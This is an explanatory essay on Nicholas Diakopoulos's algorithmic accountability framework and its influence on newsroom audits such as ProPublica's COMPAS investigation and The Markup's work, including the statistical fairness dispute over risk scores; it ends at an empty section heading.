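# Nicholas Diakopoulos's algorithmic accountability framework: its influence and its critics

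## What Diakopoulos proposed

Algorithmic accountability is the practice of making the people and organisations behind an algorithm explain, justify and answer for what it does. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a researcher in computational journalism (the use of computing to find and report news), popularised the phrase in 2013 while a fellow at Columbia University's journalism school. He proposed that journalists investigate powerful algorithms much as they already investigate ministries and companies, and rely largely on testing the algorithms from outside.

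*Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (Diakopoulos, 2013) defines an algorithm as a series of steps for solving a problem or reaching a defined outcome. Long division and recipes both fit this definition. Diakopoulos focuses on algorithms that run on computers because a single one can affect very large numbers of people.

Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor owes an account of what they have done to the forum, which may be a court, a regulator, a legislature or a public such as a newspaper's readers. The forum can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose consequences. Because a forum cannot sanction an algorithm itself, the account has to come from the people who designed, bought or run it. Diakopoulos takes the same view in *The Algorithms Beat*, a later handbook chapter, and he sees journalism as one contributor among several. Journalism brings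 public pressure, while legal, political and academic forums have means of their own. Some definitions go further than requiring an account, and *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, a guide for developers, adds a duty to mitigate harm.

An audit is an independent assessment of a particular system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone to account. A black-box audit uses only the system's inputs and outputs, not its code, training data or internal workings. Diakopoulos at first called this "reverse engineering", but in the handbook chapter he calls it auditing, a technique researchers had used for decades to detect social bias in housing markets.

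### Where the idea came from

The phrase appeared in the last subheading of *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms* (2013), an article Diakopoulos wrote for the online magazine Slate. The article never defines the phrase. The credit for coining it rests on a footnote in Diakopoulos's handbook chapter, which gives the date as 2 August 2013. No earlier use of the exact phrase has surfaced.

The worry was older than Diakopoulos's work. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already argued that computerisation was steadily eroding accountability. Veale (2018), in *Fair Trade Algorithms?*, set the opening page of her article beside that of Diakopoulos's. New York University held a conference called "Governing Algorithms" in May 2013, according to NYU School of Law's *Algorithms and Accountability Conference*. The computer scientist Ed Felten also wrote of "accountable" algorithms, but in a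 narrower sense. His definition, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*, counts a public algorithm as accountable if a sceptical citizen can verify afterwards that a particular run produced the correct output. An airport screening rule could pass that test every time and still be bad. Diakopoulos wanted the public to be able to question the rule as well.

He developed the idea in an October 2013 essay in The Atlantic, which proposed reverse engineering as the way to learn a program's biases. The blog mathbabe reprinted it as *Rage against the algorithms* (2013). The fullest statement is *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, his report for Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. He dated it December 2013, but the Tow Center's page for the report gives 1 January 2014. A journal version, *Algorithmic Accountability*, appeared in *Digital Journalism* in 2015. He uses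 "algorithmic accountability reporting" to mean journalism that investigates how power is exercised through algorithms.

### Four kinds of decision

Diakopoulos argued that algorithms are powerful because they make decisions on their own or influence people's decisions by presenting some options and leaving out others. He broke this power down into four elementary decisions, each of which suggests questions for an investigator.

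Prioritising means ranking things so that some get attention at the expense of others. New York City ranked buildings for fire-code inspection by their likelihood of serious violations, and the share of inspections that ended in an order to leave an unsafe dwelling rose from 13 to 70 per cent. Diakopoulos considered this a clear improvement and said explicitly that he did not want to demonise algorithms. But officials also rank parolees and suspected illegal immigrants by risk, and a reporter should ask whether those rankings are fair or discriminatory.

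YouTube's Content ID scans uploaded videos for copyrighted music, classifies some as infringing, and can remove them. A false positive is a flagged video that the law would treat as fair use, and a false negative is an infringing video that the system passes. Tuning such a system to make fewer errors of one kind will often produce more of the other, so whoever sets the balance makes a value judgement about which errors matter more. This raises the question of which errors the maker tolerates even though they harm the public, and why.

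Associating means marking a relationship between things. Diakopoulos's example comes from an IBM white paper about software for social-service agencies, in which a man applies to become a foster parent. The software links him, through a shared address and telephone number, to a brother with a criminal conviction, and the paper concludes that approval "is not recommended". The questions are how the system defines a link and what a social worker will infer from it.

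Filtering means including or excluding information. Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, used software to scan posts before publication and passed the doubtful ones to a human censor. An investigator would want to know the editorial criteria and whether there was good reason to exclude the posts.

Real systems chain these decisions together, as when Content ID classifies a video and then filters it out. The scheme is therefore of little use for sorting systems into types, but it is valuable for turning a vague unease about "the algorithm" into questions about the criteria, error rates, definitions and training data that people chose.

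### The method, step by step

Reporters start an investigation by choosing an algorithm to examine. Diakopoulos proposed that they ask how serious its consequences are, how many people those consequences affect, and whether its errors or biases could harm the public. The first lead is often a tip or an odd result.

The next step is sampling, in which the investigator varies the inputs, records the outputs and builds up a theory of how one becomes the other. The possible inputs are usually endless, so the investigator has to choose a sample based on the question. The sample must also match what users meet in practice. Michael Keller, then at The Daily Beast, wanted to know which sensitive words the iPhone would not spell-correct, and began by querying Apple's API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). An actual phone corrected some words that the API did not, so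 Keller had to run simulated iPhones, with scripts that typed and clicked as a person would.

The investigator then looks for results that break an expectation. The expectation may be statistical, for example that prices will not vary between places by more than chance would explain. It may also come from a law, a social norm, the company's own stated policy or the behaviour of a competitor's product. This step matters more than it seems to, because inputs and outputs reveal wrongdoing only when they are compared with what the system should have done.

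Finally, Diakopoulos recommended ordinary reporting, through interviews and documents, to establish what an algorithm's designers intended. Input-output tests can reveal side effects that the designers never noticed, but they are poor evidence of intent. Scott Klein, an editor at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, had considered using a computer to detect gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for partisan gain, but he gave up the plan because gerrymandering "is a motive, not a shape".

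How far an investigator can test an algorithm depends on what they can see. A reporter who can observe both inputs and outputs, as with a search engine that anyone can query, can run something close to an experiment by changing one input and watching what happens. This isn't possible when only the outputs are visible. For example, New York's education department scored about 15 per cent of the city's teachers with a statistical model of how much each contributed to pupils' progress. News organisations obtained the scores under the state's freedom of information law, and analysis found a correlation of only 24 per cent between the same teacher's scores across different pupils or classes. The low correlation was good evidence that the scores were noisy, but it could not show why, because the model's input data stayed hidden.

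Diakopoulos thought data journalists were most often in this position, though some cases fall in between. For Message Machine, a study of campaign emails, ProPublica used recipients' survey answers as a substitute for the hidden inputs. The Wall Street Journal examined the preset plans under which executives trade their companies' shares. It could see the timing and price of every trade but none of the plans' other conditions.

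### Two worked examples

In his own test, for Slate, Diakopoulos examined autocomplete, the feature that suggests endings as a user types a search. Google and Microsoft's Bing both said publicly that they kept pornographic or adult material out of the suggestions, and he tested this. He assembled 110 sex-related words from academic linguistics and from Urban Dictionary, a website of slang, sent each to both services automatically, and noted which returned no suggestions. He took an empty result as a likely sign of blocking.

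Google blocked more words outright, while Bing often accepted a word and removed only the objectionable suggestions. Bing also offered no suggestions for "homosexual". A Microsoft spokesperson replied that "seemingly benign queries can lead to adult content". Diakopoulos then ran the words again with "child" in front. Both filters became much stricter, but several queries still produced suggestions relating to child pornography, which the companies had strong legal reasons to exclude.

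He ran a parallel test on violence, putting 348 violent verbs into templates such as "How to X". He cut the roughly 14,000 results to fewer than 1,000 by keeping only those that mentioned people or animals. He also discarded suggestions that the interfaces returned but users would never see. Google's interface, for example, returned 20 per query, while the search page showed four or ten.

The design suits its conclusion, since one bad suggestion is enough to prove that a filter fails, whatever the reason. A hand-picked list of extreme words cannot establish how often ordinary users run into such failures, and Diakopoulos did not claim that it could. In response to the test, Google's representative admitted that the company sometimes missed things and described a committee that met periodically to review complaints. Microsoft's representative said the company would remove such suggestions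 if someone pointed them out.

The second example is the Wall Street Journal's investigation of online prices in late 2012. Its reporters used proxy servers, which make a visitor appear to be somewhere else, and built artificial customer profiles out of cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. They flagged sites whose prices varied non-randomly by location, then examined them more closely. At Staples, an office-supply chain, one customer saw a stapler at $15.79 while another a few miles away saw it at $14.29, according to TheBlaze's *Think You're Getting a Good Deal?* (2012). Of more than 1,000 randomly selected products, about a third varied in price, by roughly 8 per cent on average.

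The Journal compared the pattern with factors including local income, race, population and distance to a Staples store. The pattern correlated by far most strongly with the distance from the centre of a customer's ZIP code to a rival's store. This distance appeared to explain more than 90 per cent of the pricing pattern, in the statistical sense that anyone who knew it could predict most of the variation. The Journal acknowledged that it might not have identified every factor in Staples' formula.

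Seim and Sinkinson (2016), two economists, later examined that pattern more closely in *Mixed Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, using the Journal's published data, which covered about 42,000 ZIP codes with 20 simulated visits for each. They found that Staples randomised between a high and a low price, with odds that depended on the ZIP code. The high price always appeared in about 5 per cent of the standard continental ZIP codes and never appeared in about 7.5 per cent. Almost everywhere else, visitors saw a mixture. In roughly 23 per cent of ZIP codes, the high price came up on 65 to 75 per cent of visits, so a reporter who checked one of them only once would have had about a three-in-ten chance of recording the low price and misjudging the area. Diakopoulos had warned that built-in randomness, and the experiments that websites run on their visitors, can look like noise to an outsider. Reporters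 need to sample repeatedly to deal with this. Seim and Sinkinson also collected prices themselves in spring 2013, with more than 45,000 queries, and again found two prices for about half of the 268 products they tracked.

People disagreed about what the finding meant. The mathbabe blog post *Staples.com rips off poor people* (2013) argued that poorer customers paid more. A reader objected that distance already accounted for 90 per cent of the difference, which left no evidence that income was a factor. The blogger answered that the correlation with poverty remained whatever the formula contained. The reader was addressing what went into the formula, while the blogger was addressing who ended up paying more. *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*, a summary from Investigative Reporters and Editors, gives the companies' defence that their online prices mirrored those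 of physical shops and reflected local costs.

### What he wanted disclosed

Testing from outside was meant to complement transparency, the disclosure of information by those who build or run a system. Diakopoulos saw obstacles to disclosure, trade secrets among them, but he kept working on what a reasonable standard would contain. In spring 2015 he led a workshop at the Tow Center where about 50 people from the news media and universities discussed the question. Diakopoulos, in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making*, published in 2016, sorted their ideas into five categories:

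| Category | What an organisation might disclose |
|---|---|
| Human involvement | The algorithm's purpose, who designed it, who controls it and who answers for it |
| Data | Accuracy, completeness, age and origin; how people collected, labelled and edited it |
| Model | The variables it uses, their weights, and the assumptions behind them |
| Inferences | Accuracy, margin of error, and the numbers of false positives and false negatives |
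| Algorithmic presence | Whether an algorithm is in use at all, and what it has filtered out |

Diakopoulos thought that publishing the complete source code would be "overkill" in most cases. Carmakers release crash-test results without releasing the engineering drawings, and a restaurant's hygiene score doesn't reveal its recipes. He did not expect companies to volunteer information that made them look bad, so for consequential uses such as credit scoring he looked to regulations that would require disclosure or routine audits.

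The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request existing records, but it does not oblige an agency to create new ones. If a program infers a person's race partway through a calculation, uses it, and never stores it, there is no record to request. Diakopoulos therefore proposed a Freedom of Information Processing Act, under which members of the public could submit test data and a government agency would have to run it through its algorithm and return the results. A journalist might submit two records that were identical except for race and compare what came back.

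The proposal would let outsiders choose the inputs to systems that otherwise reveal at most their outputs, so they could run the kind of experiment that was impossible with the New York teachers' scores. The formula would stay secret. However, the paired test would miss a program that disadvantages a group through something correlated with race, such as address, because two records that differ only in race would get the same score. An agency's critics would need larger and more realistic sets of test data to detect that.

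In the handbook chapter, written after several years of such investigations, Diakopoulos told reporters to concentrate on an algorithm's outcomes and impacts before trying to explain its exact mechanism. In a study of the ride-hailing company Uber in Washington, DC, for example, he and a colleague sampled waiting times across the city and found that areas with more residents of colour tended to have longer waits for a car, even after controlling for income, poverty and population density. They could not attribute the disparity to Uber's software, because drivers also choose where to go, but the finding about waiting times still held. He wrote that such a result is a first diagnosis and an alarm, which people in other forums can then investigate.

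## How newsrooms came to audit algorithms

Diakopoulos published his method in 2013. ProPublica audited a criminal risk score in 2016, and two of the journalists behind that audit left to found The Markup, a newsroom that made such audits its main business. Despite this sequence, the evidence that his method led to the later work is thin, and some of it suggests otherwise.

### Who influenced whom

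ProPublica knew of the idea early. Its journalist Scott Klein was among those Diakopoulos interviewed for the Tow Center report. When Diakopoulos presented a draft at Columbia on 5 December 2013, Klein responded to it on a panel with the mathematician Cathy O'Neil and Clifford Stein of Columbia. Diakopoulos later thanked the three for feedback that had "greatly improved the work", so the documented influence at that meeting was Klein's on Diakopoulos.

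ProPublica also adopted the phrase. In an award entry for its series on algorithms, reproduced in Seenthis' *Machine Bias*, it described its subject as what Steve Coll had "rightly called 'algorithmic accountability'". Coll was dean of the journalism school where Diakopoulos had written his report, so the phrase may well have reached ProPublica through him, but the passage credits only Coll and does not mention Diakopoulos.

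Diakopoulos, for his part, had built much of the method out of work that reporters had already finished. Jeff Larson and Al Shaw of ProPublica published Message Machine in July 2012, a year before the phrase appeared in Slate. Larson went on to work on Machine Bias, the 2016 audit, and to co-found The Markup. The Staples investigation has a similar link to Julia Angwin, who led Machine Bias. It belonged to "What They Know", a Wall Street Journal series on online tracking that began with an article of Angwin's in July 2010, according to its technical consultant, Soltani, in *Wall Street Journal’s “What They Know” Series*. Angwin oversaw the series, as D’Ignazio, in *5 questions on data and accountability with Julia Angwin*, notes. Three colleagues had the byline on the price story, but Angwin wrote "we found" when describing the Staples results in her book *Dragnet Nation*, in a passage that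 appears in Sullivan, in *Are you paying more than everybody else when you shop online?*

Angwin told a ProPublica podcast that her first attempts at what became Machine Bias were "all over the place." She suspected that airline websites were showing different people different prices, and ran many tests of such algorithms before turning to criminal justice. She told WNYC Studios that she had looked for the algorithm with the highest stakes and had chosen the kind that helps decide whether a defendant goes free. When she and Larson left ProPublica to start their own newsroom, she traced the plan to a team of programmers and reporters she had built at the Journal in 2010, according to Nieman Lab's *Former ProPublica journalists are launching a newsroom* (2018).

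Angwin does not credit Diakopoulos in any of these accounts, and Larson's statement at The Markup's founding does not mention him either. Angwin and Diakopoulos did appear together at a 2017 data journalism conference. Lung's *Holding algorithms accountable* reports that Angwin argued there for examining an algorithm's outcomes rather than its formula, and said transparency might be necessary but was not sufficient. That is close to Diakopoulos's position, but by then Machine Bias was almost a year old. Diakopoulos claims little credit. His handbook chapter presents Machine Bias as an example of the reporting he had named, not as a result of his naming it.

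The record shows that Diakopoulos and journalists had personal contact and shared a vocabulary, and that he described in general terms what a few newsrooms were working out case by case. His report may also have made ProPublica's editors more willing to back a long and expensive audit, but that is a guess.

### Machine Bias as an audit

In 2014 Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, warned that risk scores might be introducing bias into the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, and ProPublica tried to do so itself in *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016. Dozens of scores were in use, but Julia Angwin wanted a story of national scope, which narrowed the choice to the two large commercial vendors. She chose Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS. Her team spent six months learning about risk scores before it collected any data, she recalled in Reimagining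 the Internet's *Julia Angwin on The Markup’s Groundbreaking Data Journalism*. Public defenders she met had not known that their own courtroom used the scores.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the procedure. The reporters picked Broward County, Florida, because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS when deciding whether to hold people before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. Angwin said in *What journalists can do to hold algorithms to account* that they still had to hire a lawyer to get the scores. The sheriff's office eventually released scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica discarded scores from parole, probation or other stages, which left 11,757 people.

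The scores were predictions, so the reporters next had to find out what each person had gone on to do. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong dates produced some false matches. The team found an error rate of 3.75 per cent in a random sample of 400 cases.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, wrote in its guide for practitioners that the score was meant to predict a new offence within two years. ProPublica therefore counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated scores of 5 and above as predictions of reoffending because Northpointe said in the guide that medium and high scores drew more interest from supervising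 agencies.

For the central test, the reporters kept the 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 medium or high risk, a rate of 44.9 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of people arrested again whom COMPAS had rated low risk.

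| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| Share of those flagged who were arrested again | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to flag Black defendants who did not reoffend as white defendants who did not, and it more often failed to flag white defendants who did reoffend. The disparity persisted when ProPublica counted only high scores, not medium ones, as predictions of crime, with a false positive rate for Black defendants three times that for white defendants. In a regression on 6,172 people that controlled for prior offences, age, sex and whether the person reoffended, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. Northpointe rejected the analysis, and researchers have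 argued ever since about whether such figures amount to bias.

COMPAS also produces a separate score for violence. Of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime, only 20 per cent did so. Angwin found this so hard to believe that she had Larson recalculate it four times, ran the numbers herself, and then had the team run them four more times. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is low partly because violent reoffending was fairly rare, and rare events are hard to predict. In the sample ProPublica used for its regression on violence, 652 of 4,020 defendants, or about 16 per cent, reoffended violently within two years.

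ProPublica's reporters compared COMPAS scores with later events, an approach that differed somewhat from the experiment Diakopoulos had described in 2013. They could not feed COMPAS invented defendants and watch the scores change, and they did not try to reconstruct the formula. Diakopoulos had urged reporters to look at false positives and ask whom they harmed, but ProPublica credits a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional services as the model for its error tables. Whiteacre studied 532 men in a work-release programme and found that a rival score wrongly rated 42.7 per cent of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7 per cent of white men. He urged prisons and probation services to run the same simple check on their own data.

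### The Markup

Angwin had found it hard to do this kind of work inside a general newsroom. A large one might have ten data reporters for hundreds of colleagues, she said, and she was "always sort of in trouble" for using too much of the data reporters' time. With Larson and Sue Gardner, the former head of the Wikimedia Foundation, she founded The Markup, a newsroom where about half the staff would be programmers. The Markup (2018) announced $20 million from Craigslist founder Craig Newmark and $2 million from the Knight Foundation, which had also helped fund Diakopoulos's report. Angwin said the aim was to expand the work she and Larson had begun at ProPublica. The site launched in February 2020.

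Julia Angwin described The Markup's method in a farewell essay for the site in 2023. Reporters began with a tip or a hunch and turned it into a statement that data could refute. They could test "Facebook did not keep its promise to stop recommending political groups", for example, but not "Facebook is irredeemably bad". They then usually had to build their own dataset, because organisations rich enough to assemble large ones seldom collect evidence against themselves. Before publication they sent the data, code and analysis, but never the article, to outside experts and to the company under investigation. Angwin called the company's check "adversarial review", and reasoned that nobody has a stronger incentive to find a mistake than the subject of the story. Finally, they published their workings and the limitations. In an investigation of mortgage approvals, for instance, The Markup disclosed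 that its reporter had been unable to obtain applicants' credit scores.

Diakopoulos ended his 2013 report by asking reporters to write up their methods so that others could repeat them, and The Markup did this more thoroughly than almost anyone else. Angwin cited the scientific method as her inspiration.

In The Markup's *Our First Year* (2021), she listed seven approaches that the staff had used so far:

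| Approach | What the reporters did | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Secret document | Obtained a company's price list through a records request | Allstate's car insurance |
| Experiment | Signed a new email account up to hundreds of political newsletters | Gmail's sorting of mail into inboxes |
| Scrape and classify | Collected search results automatically and sorted them with software | Google's promotion of its own products |
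| Tool | Built Blacklight, which scans any website that a reader enters | Tracking of visitors |
| Honey pot | Drew on the feed of a reporter who had long followed hate groups | Facebook's advertising and its links between extremist pages |
| Court records | Searched for lawsuits over harmful errors | Software that screens tenants |
| Panel | Paid people to share what appeared in their feeds | Facebook's news feed |

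Not all of these are black-box audits. Reporters who searched court records did not test the software. They searched the records because they could not get figures on how many people landlords had wrongly refused. The lawsuits showed a pattern of serious mistakes, but not how common the mistakes were.

The Markup's first investigation, into Allstate, used a document that the insurer had filed with regulators in Maryland. The document listed the price that Allstate proposed to charge each of its customers in the state, so the reporters did not need to sample. They analysed the prices and concluded that the company's algorithm charged more to customers it predicted would not shop around. Angwin called the result a "suckers list".

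For the Google story, Leon Yin scraped more than 15,000 search results and wrote software to distinguish Google's own products on each page from links to other sites. Google's products took up 41 per cent of the first page and 63 per cent of the first screen on a mobile phone. Both figures depend on what counts as a Google product, and The Markup published results under different definitions in its methodology. Angwin acknowledged that anyone who used Google could already see roughly what was happening. The Markup spent nearly a year measuring it because, she wrote, the quality of Google's results affects nearly everyone in the world. A House of Representatives antitrust report later cited the finding.

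Citizen Browser, the panel, was the most ambitious of the seven. Everyone's Facebook feed is different, so no reporter can see what the platform shows people in general. The Markup paid more than 1,000 people to install a custom browser that captured the top of their feeds once or twice a day, and then stripped out anything that could identify them or their friends. The project took eight developers ten months to build and cost about half a million dollars a year to run. At ProPublica, Angwin had tried a cheaper version with volunteers, but the readers who took part were mostly liberal, and so were the ads they received. Paying participants reduced this bias, but the panel still had more Biden voters than Trump voters.

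The panel's data showed that Facebook went on recommending political groups after telling Congress that it had stopped. An unbalanced panel can support that finding, because a handful of recommendations is enough to contradict Facebook's statement. The finding that Facebook never labelled any of Donald Trump's posts "false" needs more care, since the panel could only record labels that appeared in its members' feeds. The reporters also found that Trump and Biden voters saw very different news. They could not tell how much of this difference came from Facebook's algorithm and how much from people's choice of friends, because they had deleted the data on friends to protect privacy.

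### What the audits changed

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compared audits by the kind of organisation that did them. The researchers gathered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, mostly from the proceedings of computing conferences, and then examined selected cases from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies. For each group they recorded why the auditors acted, how they worked and what changed as a direct result. They defined change broadly, so press coverage of a neglected harm could count.

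They concluded that journalists' audits had the most impact. Their examples include a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements, and the abolition of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that had favoured wealthy urban patients. The effects of academic audits were usually unclear. Only 14 per cent of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms contained the word "accountability", and few of these papers demanded a particular remedy. Gender Shades, an audit of commercial facial analysis software, however, led companies to improve their systems. Other groups also had successes, such as the British data protection regulator's £12.7 million fine against TikTok and the American Civil Liberties Union's injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts in Idaho. The effects of consultants'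 audits were mostly impossible to establish, because clients commission the work and much of it stays private.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues examined only ProPublica and The Markup, which they chose for their prominence. They were therefore comparing some of the best newsroom audits with a broad range of academic papers, and they had no common scale for impact. Their study is good evidence that a newsroom audit can change a system, but it doesn't show whether a typical one does.

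Birhane and colleagues call Machine Bias the precedent for the whole field of algorithm auditing. But two years after it was published, Angwin told a journalism festival that "there hasn't been much change" in the use of risk scores, and that most of the places using COMPAS were still using it. The discussion had moved to computer scientists, who were debating how to build a better risk score.

In her 2021 review, Angwin called it "kind of insane" that reporters had to do so much engineering. A reporter covering airlines would request records from the Federal Aviation Administration without expecting to inspect the planes. But no regulator oversaw the big technology companies, she wrote, so The Markup had to do the inspecting. If she is right, journalists score well in a comparison like Birhane and colleagues' partly because the regulator that should outperform them does not exist.

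Her own cases complicate the remark a little. The Allstate story was possible because the company had to file its prices with Maryland's insurance regulator. Facebook's housing advertisements also show how much reporters depend on other institutions. In 2016 Angwin bought a housing advertisement that excluded Black people from its audience, and Facebook approved it. Facebook promised a fix but approved the same advertisement when she tried again. By her account, the company removed the option only in the summer of 2020, after fair-housing groups had repeated the test and the federal housing department had sued.

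### From The Markup to Amsterdam

Angwin left The Markup in 2023, having earlier lost and regained the editorship. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom covering California, took over The Markup in 2024. In February 2024, Angwin launched Proof News, which extends the same approach to subjects such as climate change. Each story carries an "ingredients label" stating its hypothesis, sample size, techniques, findings and limitations, according to Nieman Lab's *Proof News is Julia Angwin’s attempt to bring the scientific method* (2024). Proof News started with six staff, compared with almost 30 at The Markup. Angwin said journalism moves too fast for formal peer review, and that she treats the scientific method as something to aim for.

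One of the most substantial newsroom audits since then examined Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam had built to select welfare applications for further investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative nonprofit, published the audit in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city had consulted experts, tested the model for bias and adjusted it when the tests found some. But in a pilot on real applications, the model's errors fell unfairly on different groups, and the city abandoned the project. Amsterdam gave the reporters versions of the model and data on its performance, so they could examine the model itself, whereas ProPublica had needed a lawyer just to see the scores.

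## What researchers took from it, and the limits of testing from outside

The clearest academic credit Diakopoulos has received is for the term "algorithmic accountability." In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) wrote that the term first gained prominence with his paper on how journalists might investigate algorithms. They traced other computer science work on accountability to different origins, such as a proposal to make data leaks easy to trace so that the law could punish whoever caused them.

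Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, reviewed 242 English-language articles published from 2008 to 2018 for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now FAccT). Although Diakopoulos had popularised the name of the subject, Wieringa arranged the literature around a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. Others cite Diakopoulos on narrower points. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), for example, cites him when it argues that standards of good practice alone cannot guarantee accountability.

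In 2016 Diakopoulos also co-wrote *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* with twelve others connected with FAT/ML, the workshops that preceded FAccT. The guide's five principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Under it, developers should answer questions about each principle in a social impact statement, revisit the statement at least three times from the design stage onward, and publish it when the system launches.

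Some of these demands would make a reporter's work much easier. The *Principles* say developers should let outsiders query the system through an API and allow automated public audits in their terms of service. Developers should also calculate false positive and false negative rates for different groups, as ProPublica did from outside for COMPAS. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, includes the *Principles* in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, though a listing does not show that any developer follows them.

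Academic auditing has a second, older source. Social scientists had long tested landlords for discrimination by sending them pairs of applicants who differed only in race. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues adapted this tradition to algorithms, and Diakopoulos cites them for it in his handbook chapter. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, calls their paper the first methodological overview of algorithm auditing and sorts audits into five designs: reading the code, querying a system directly, building fake users, building fake users whose actions affect real people, and hiring real users to report what they see.

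Bandy's review suggests that Sandvig and colleagues' work mattered more to academics than Diakopoulos's. To find audits, Bandy searched for phrases such as "algorithmic accountability" and for papers that cited any of three influential works often named as motivation for audit studies. The three included one by Sandvig and colleagues but none by Diakopoulos. The review included 62 audits, 25 of them of search engines.

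### The dispute over COMPAS

Journalism influenced fairness research most directly through Machine Bias, ProPublica's audit of COMPAS. ProPublica published the data behind the audit, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) described as perhaps the most widely used dataset in the study of algorithmic fairness. Researchers also took up ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe. In a 37-page critique, Northpointe argued that COMPAS was unbiased because its scores were equally predictive for Black and white defendants. The company wrote that the disparity in errors was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica replied in July 2016 that this was true "but not the whole story".

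Northpointe and ProPublica counted the same mistakes as shares of different groups. Northpointe calculated what share of the defendants COMPAS had flagged as medium or high risk did not reoffend. The results were fairly even, at 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white defendants. ProPublica calculated what share of the defendants who did not reoffend had been flagged, and found 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants.

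These figures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them in its reply when it described the 45 per cent as a share of the higher-risk Black defendants. In a separate technical reply, it inferred from another statistic that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, but in its own data the Black defendants reoffended slightly more often.

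Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two ways of counting are connected. For any group and any cut-off score,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, which Northpointe wanted to be equal across groups. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score rated low.

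The formula follows from counting people. A share p of the group reoffends, and the score correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these three quantities gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives their share of those who do not reoffend.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. In both, 60 per cent of the people the score flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and the score misses 40 per cent of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 300 of them, and it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who do not, a rate of about 17 per cent. Although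 the score is equally predictive for both groups, people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first.

Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17 per cent while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would make the score miss about 74 per cent of that group's reoffenders, against 40 per cent in the other group. As long as base rates differ and the score makes mistakes, two groups with equal PPVs cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova found that COMPAS came close to equal PPVs at the cut-off ProPublica used and at higher ones.

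A careful developer who aimed for equal PPVs would also have produced some disparity, so the one ProPublica found does not show that Northpointe put race into its formula or did its statistics badly. The disparity can still do harm. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high rating added 12 months, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who do not reoffend would get about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. Where a high score brings extra support instead of punishment, the same gap could benefit Black defendants. Chouldechova concluded that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

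Diakopoulos sided with ProPublica, objecting in his handbook chapter that Northpointe's definition of fairness ignored how many more of the mistakes fell on Black people. Northpointe had considered the errors and dismissed them as "of no practical use" to people working in criminal justice. His objection was a judgement about whose point of view should count, which the formula can neither support nor refute. The statistician Andrew Gelman made much the same point to ProPublica, saying that a score might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence and biased from the defendant's.

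Diakopoulos acknowledged that stories about unfairness depend on a definition of fairness, which may reflect political assumptions. This is a weak point in his method, which compares a system's behaviour with an expectation. When he tested autocomplete, Google and Microsoft had supplied the expectation by announcing what they filtered out. For COMPAS there was no agreed standard of fairness, and ProPublica and Northpointe chose different ones.

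The formula also takes the base rate as given, and in Broward County that rate was based on arrests. If the police there arrested Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates came from policing, and a score with equal PPVs would reproduce that part.

### What inputs and outputs leave open

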